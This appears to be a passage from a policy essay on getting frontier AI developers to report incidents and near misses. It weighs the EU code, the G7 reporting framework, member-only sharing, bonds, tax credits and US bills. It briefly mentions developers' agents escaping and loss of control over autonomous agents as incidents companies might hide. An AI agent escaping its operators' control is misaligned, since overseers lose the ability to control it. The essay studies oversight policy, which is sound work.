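According to the European Commission, the AI Office promised that for the first year, if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, it would treat the company as acting in good faith and help it comply. This leniency ended in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies, though the office expected its technical discussions with them to continue and intensify (CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

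On 29 August, the office sent one group of its first formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Because those companies had ignored a legal duty as well as the talks, the requests are only weak evidence that cooperation spares a company formal scrutiny.

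Signing has not protected companies after serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in full and reportedly face formal proceedings. There are no reports of a similar plan for Meta, which refused to sign and has also disclosed an incident. Meta's incident may have been less serious, but a company that signed hoping for less trouble with regulators could reasonably feel disappointed.

Many of the leading developers have signed the code, but this is weak evidence that rewards alone can bring companies into a voluntary programme. The signatories would have had to comply with the Act anyway, and signing was the easiest way to do so. American developers have no comparable legal duty that reporting near misses to CAISI would help them meet.

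The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework gives companies less reason to join. Developers answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes their answers. Twenty organisations filed in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft from the United States and many from Japan, such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. There appears to be no published research on why others did not file. Because the answers are public and joining brings little beyond good publicity, a company has a strong incentive to describe its best procedures and leave out its failures.

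### Information for members only

A reporting programme can also reward companies by sharing what it learns from the others. Hospitals valued this at least as much as legal protection, and hospital staff often complained about a lack of feedback.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it. Members would learn about one another's incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, while commercially sensitive details about how a model was built would go only to the government. The proposal, several of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, responds to developers' fear that they will expose themselves while their competitors stay out.

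Reciprocity stops companies from benefiting without contributing, but it can leave a dangerous fault uncorrected. If OpenAI had told only members of a programme about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic had not joined, Anthropic might never have checked its own tests. A programme could avoid this by sending urgent warnings to everyone and reserving detailed analysis for members.

A company might also hand over trivial reports just to gain access. The programme would then need someone to judge whether each member was contributing enough, which is hard when only the member knows what it has left out.

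### A refundable bond

Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. They don't say how large the deposit should be or who should judge good faith.

A bond raises the expected cost of concealment only if the concealment might be discovered. In the near-miss example, the chance of discovery was 2%, so the company would have to risk losing $30 million to add the missing $600,000 to the expected cost of silence. If it got the money back in five equal yearly payments, only $12 million would remain at stake after three years, adding just $240,000. The deterrent would weaken with each repayment unless the company topped up the bond.

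The proposal would do more to keep members than to recruit them. A company that gains nothing by reporting will not usually pay $30 million to do so. But if six developers wanted to report and each worried that the others would drop out, a bond could reassure them. The bond would also give whoever controlled the money a way to punish members. If a body like NASA held it, that body would lose some of the independence that makes people willing to confide in it.

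### Tax credits, contracts and medals

In *Catalytic Regulation*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Arbel (2026) argues that rewards suit a period when American politicians have little interest in new rules. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes tax credits for safety research, a tax break for customers who use AI systems with a safety certificate, and a presidential medal for safety breakthroughs. Companies that led on safety could also get priority for government contracts, faster security clearances and simpler compliance.

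Arbel's model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop medicines for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the Act's credit changed where they spent some of it. AI developers are in a similar position. The main difficulty, which Arbel acknowledges, is telling safety research from work that only makes a model more capable.

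The evidence for awards is less convincing than it looks. Workplaces in a voluntary programme run by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration have injury rates about 50% below their industry average, according to Arbel. But workplaces have to meet the programme's standards to get in, so members would be safer than average even if membership had no effect. The Baldrige Award, a federal prize for quality, produced benefits estimated at 820 times its cost, but the estimate comes from an analysis done for NIST, which runs the award.

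Most of these rewards would be for research or good products, not for admitting failures. A company competing for a safety medal might be even more reluctant to reveal that its agents had escaped. Officials could make candid reporting a condition of the prize, but to enforce that they would again have to know what a company was hiding.

Government contracts are probably the largest reward, but also the hardest to trust. The Pentagon has already used its buying power to pressure Anthropic. A developer might provide safety reports in exchange for priority for contracts, then find that officials expected something else.

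| Reward or penalty | Tried in other fields | Tried with frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Findings returned to members | Yes, for hospitals and carmakers | Partly, through feedback on model tests and the industry's own sharing scheme |
| Lighter supervision | Yes, for polluters | Yes, in the EU code |
| Public recognition | Yes, in 33/50 and the Baldrige Award | Yes, through public signings and lists, but not as a prize for reporting |
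| Priority for government contracts | Arbel cites guaranteed purchases of vaccines | No known case as a reward for reporting |
| Tax credits | Yes, for rare-disease drugs | No known credit specifically for AI safety |
| Refundable bond for joining | No example in the proposal | No known case |

### Pressure and candour

Pressure works better for getting companies to join than for getting them to be frank. A developer that is afraid to refuse can provide its model but answer every question narrowly and not disclose near misses it wasn't asked about.

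EPA could compare the promises companies made under its voluntary 33/50 programme with their reported emissions, because the law required factories to report toxic releases to a public inventory whether or not their owners joined. The programme needed companies to cut emissions, whereas a government that collects AI incident reports needs them to disclose incidents it doesn't know about.

Short and Toffel's findings on self-policing cut both ways, since companies kept their promises better without an explicit threat but also under close surveillance.

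Supporters of a tougher approach reply that voluntary schemes work only when companies believe something worse will follow if the schemes fail. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that the implicit threat of government action gives companies a reason to keep their word. Widely adopted commitments can also influence what courts regard as reasonable care, so a company that ignores them may be easier to sue. But Wildeford warns that companies can abandon voluntary commitments with few immediate consequences if nobody is paying attention.

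The 33/50 studies give this argument some support, since companies that had recently faced enforcement were more likely to join. But punishing companies for refusing to join will mostly just get them to sign up. A government gives them a reason to disclose serious failures if it punishes them for hiding those failures and has inspectors or protected whistleblowers who might find them.

A general threat of regulation also gives each company a reason to leave cooperation to the others. Suppose a new law would cost a developer $100 million, and its cooperation would make that law five percentage points less likely. Cooperating would be worth $5 million to the developer. In an industry of 10,000 polluters, one company's behaviour would barely change the odds. With six major developers, each has more influence but would still prefer the other five to do the reporting.

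### The bills in Congress

The November 2026 elections have made the threat of federal law more serious. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models. President Trump can still veto a bill, so the timing and content of any law remain uncertain.

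The FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, would require developers to report AI incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed requiring companies to report loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards, which would cover much of what they can now withhold.

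While these proposals are undecided, they could make companies more forthcoming, because a good record of voluntary reporting would help the industry argue that it doesn't need a law. That incentive fades if a law looks inevitable. In the example above, cooperation that lowered the chance of a law by only one percentage point would be worth $1 million, no more than the cost of writing a report.

A candid report could also help the bills pass, because sponsors of a bill on rogue agents would want to quote a developer's account of how its agents escaped. A company that expects this may wait until reporting is compulsory, when its competitors will have to reveal their failures too.

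Once a law is in force, the government will depend less on goodwill to hear about serious incidents, but it will still need voluntary reports of any near misses that fall outside the legal definition. Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would support voluntary reporting of flaws and vulnerabilities, so Congress could combine it with compulsory reporting of serious harm.

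The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act could make that combination harder to run. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary could shut down a model under the Act. A developer that saw an ambiguous warning sign would have to consider whether reporting it voluntarily to CAISI might lead to a suspension. Congress could reduce that fear by having developers send near-miss reports to a body outside the department, and by limiting when that body may pass them on, with an exception for immediate danger.
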